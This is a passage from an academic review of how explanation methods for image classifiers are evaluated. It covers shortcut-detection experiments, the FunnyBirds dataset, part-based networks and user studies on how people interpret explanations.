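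Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people can see. They trained 100 networks with a shortcut and 100 without on simple pictures of shapes. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe or noise. They then trained a detector network to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. They tested the detector on explanations from 60 unseen networks, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

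With Integrated Gradients, the detector was right for 72% to 83% of explanations on one dataset and at least 98.7% on the other. On the second dataset, it was nearly as accurate for images that lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, even though a person would see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those heat maps.

This result challenges the claim that the information is missing, but the detector had been trained on 70 networks with the same shortcut, so the shortcut was not unknown. The detector may also have detected other side effects of training on altered images. A company could use such a detector to screen for a list of suspected shortcuts, but it would have to train many networks for each one. The experiment does not show that the detector would detect a new kind of shortcut.

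### Birds with removable parts

Testing with a shortcut covers one feature at a time. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) provides a dataset for testing the importance of every part of a bird. It contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program can draw the same bird without its beak, so the beak doesn't have to be covered with a grey rectangle. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so such birds are familiar to the network.

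Among other things, they test whether explanations:

- mark a set of parts that is enough to identify the species;
- rank the parts in the same order as the falls in the logit when each part is missing;
- mark the right parts when asked about two other species, each of which shares two different parts with the bird.

The tests covered 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Integrated Gradients did best on average among methods that work with any network, but the order of the methods changed from one network to another. All the methods did poorly at ranking the parts. They often identified the important areas but not how important each one was. This matters for PCEvE because its class histogram depends on which part ranks first.

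The ranking test may be partly to blame. The 50 species were chosen at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so when the tail is missing, the other four parts still identify the species about 86% of the time, and the figure is higher when any other part is missing. A good network may therefore lose little when one part is missing, which makes the order of the five small effects hard to predict. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats each part as if the network processed it separately.

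The dataset can also test networks with built-in explanations. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by matching patches of the image to patches of training images. Of 1,000 patches from test images, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as their match, and about a quarter touched no part of the bird.

FunnyBirds tests explanations of single images, but it could also test broader ones. Researchers choose the parts of each species, so they could create two species that differ only in the beak. A class-level explanation of the difference between them should then give nearly all the importance to the beak.

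### Whether planted features are too easy

One objection is that planted features are simpler than natural ones. A watermark has sharp edges and a fixed size, and a cartoon bird has five separate parts, whereas a network used in practice may rely on a faint texture or a combination of features with no name. Hesse and colleagues accept that their images do not represent all the challenges of natural ones, but argue that a controlled test is useful as long as methods still do poorly on it. They recommend using it together with tests on natural images. Their results hardly changed when they tried real backgrounds and textured parts.

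This reply is convincing when a method fails, since there is little reason to trust a method with a subtler feature if it misses a planted one. Success is weaker evidence, because the method may work only for features that are easy to see. The blurred background shows that planted features can also be hard to see, and the networks Adebayo and colleagues tested relied on it as strongly as on the tag.

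Another response is to keep natural photographs and build a network whose reliance on each part is known. Tomczyk and colleagues built one that computes the evidence for each part and each pair of parts from those parts' pixels alone, then sums this evidence to produce its logits. They replaced one part of a bird with the same part of a bird of the runner-up species, 1,040 times in all. The original explanation, with only the swapped part's evidence replaced, predicted the network's new decision every time. For a version of the network that let information pass between parts, it predicted the new decision 84.4% of the time.

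The perfect score mostly confirms that the network works as designed, and it depends on keeping the division into parts fixed. When a part was covered and the program had to find the parts again, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Still, running PCEvE or a heat-map method on such a network would be a useful new test, because the right answer would be known for natural features.

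### What readers infer from one explanation

According to *ExSum* (2022), people mostly base their claims about a model's behaviour on an informal reading of one or a few explanations. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues studied whether explanations of single predictions make people overestimate how well they understand a model. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people did draw conclusions about the whole model from these explanations. It also found people making the opposite mistake, using an explanation of the whole model to infer the reasons for a single prediction.

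In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how such mistakes arise by interviewing nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scores applications for a higher credit-card limit. The participants saw three explanations for one applicant, "Alex": the contribution of each feature, the smallest changes that would produce a better score, and how Alex's score would change as each feature varied.

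Participants read the explanations correctly, but they also drew conclusions that the explanations did not support. All nine assumed that the trends for Alex would hold for other applicants. This is right only if features do not interact. If they do, a higher income, for example, could help one applicant and make no difference to another. Four participants also took a feature's negative contribution as a sign of how the score would respond if that feature changed.

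Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that supplied more explanations. One participant called it "very confusing" that the ranking of features for the whole model differed from the ranking for Alex. The chatbot had given the right information but had not explained why the two rankings could differ.

The interviews may overstate how often people generalise on their own initiative, because the researchers asked participants to predict a second applicant's score from Alex's explanations, which invites a guess. The interviews do show that people rarely object that the information is missing. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users why an explanation cannot answer their question before giving them one that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise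 unsupported conclusions.

### Whether explanations help people judge a model

In the best-known positive result, from Ribeiro and colleagues, SP-LIME's selections helped people pick the better of two newsgroup classifiers. Their task was easier than that of the participants who rated dog-breed classifiers, because they could compare two classifiers and the shortcut was readable words such as "Posting".

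*Best of both worlds* (2021) tested explanations at two levels by asking people to predict an image classifier's output. Their accuracy was 69% with no explanation, 65% with an explanation of the whole model, and 82% with both that and an explanation for each image. The whole-model explanation did not help on its own and may have slightly reduced accuracy. No group saw only the explanations for each image, so the study can't show whether the whole-model explanation added anything to them.

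In a pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues, 33 people used four kinds of explanation for single bird photographs. In one task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. In the other, they judged from one explanation whether the network's prediction was right. ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer are networks with built-in explanations based on parts or patches.

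| Explanation | Picked the true species | Picked the network's answer | Judged correctness (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomczyk and colleagues' network | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The new network's lead in the first column is significant against PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02) but not against Grad-CAM (p = 0.81) or ProtoViT (p = 0.65). Even the lead over PDiscoFormer would not be significant after correcting for the six comparisons tested. The networks also differed between kinds of explanation, so the results do not isolate the effect of the explanations.

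The new network's explanations predict the effect of removing a part far better than those of the other part-based networks, but the last column shows that people who saw them accepted 59% of its wrong predictions, compared with 43% for Grad-CAM. This suggests, though the study was small, that faithful explanations don't always help people spot errors. A faithful explanation shows why a network gave an answer, and the reasons for a wrong answer can look as convincing as the reasons for a right one.

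A similar study could test PCEvE's histograms at each level. One group would see the histogram for a single drawing, another the histogram for its class, a third both, and a fourth neither. Everyone would then predict the network's answer for new drawings, some with the hair or feet covered. Comparing the groups would show what each level adds, and the covered drawings would show whether people had learned what the network relies on or were naming the figure's gender themselves.
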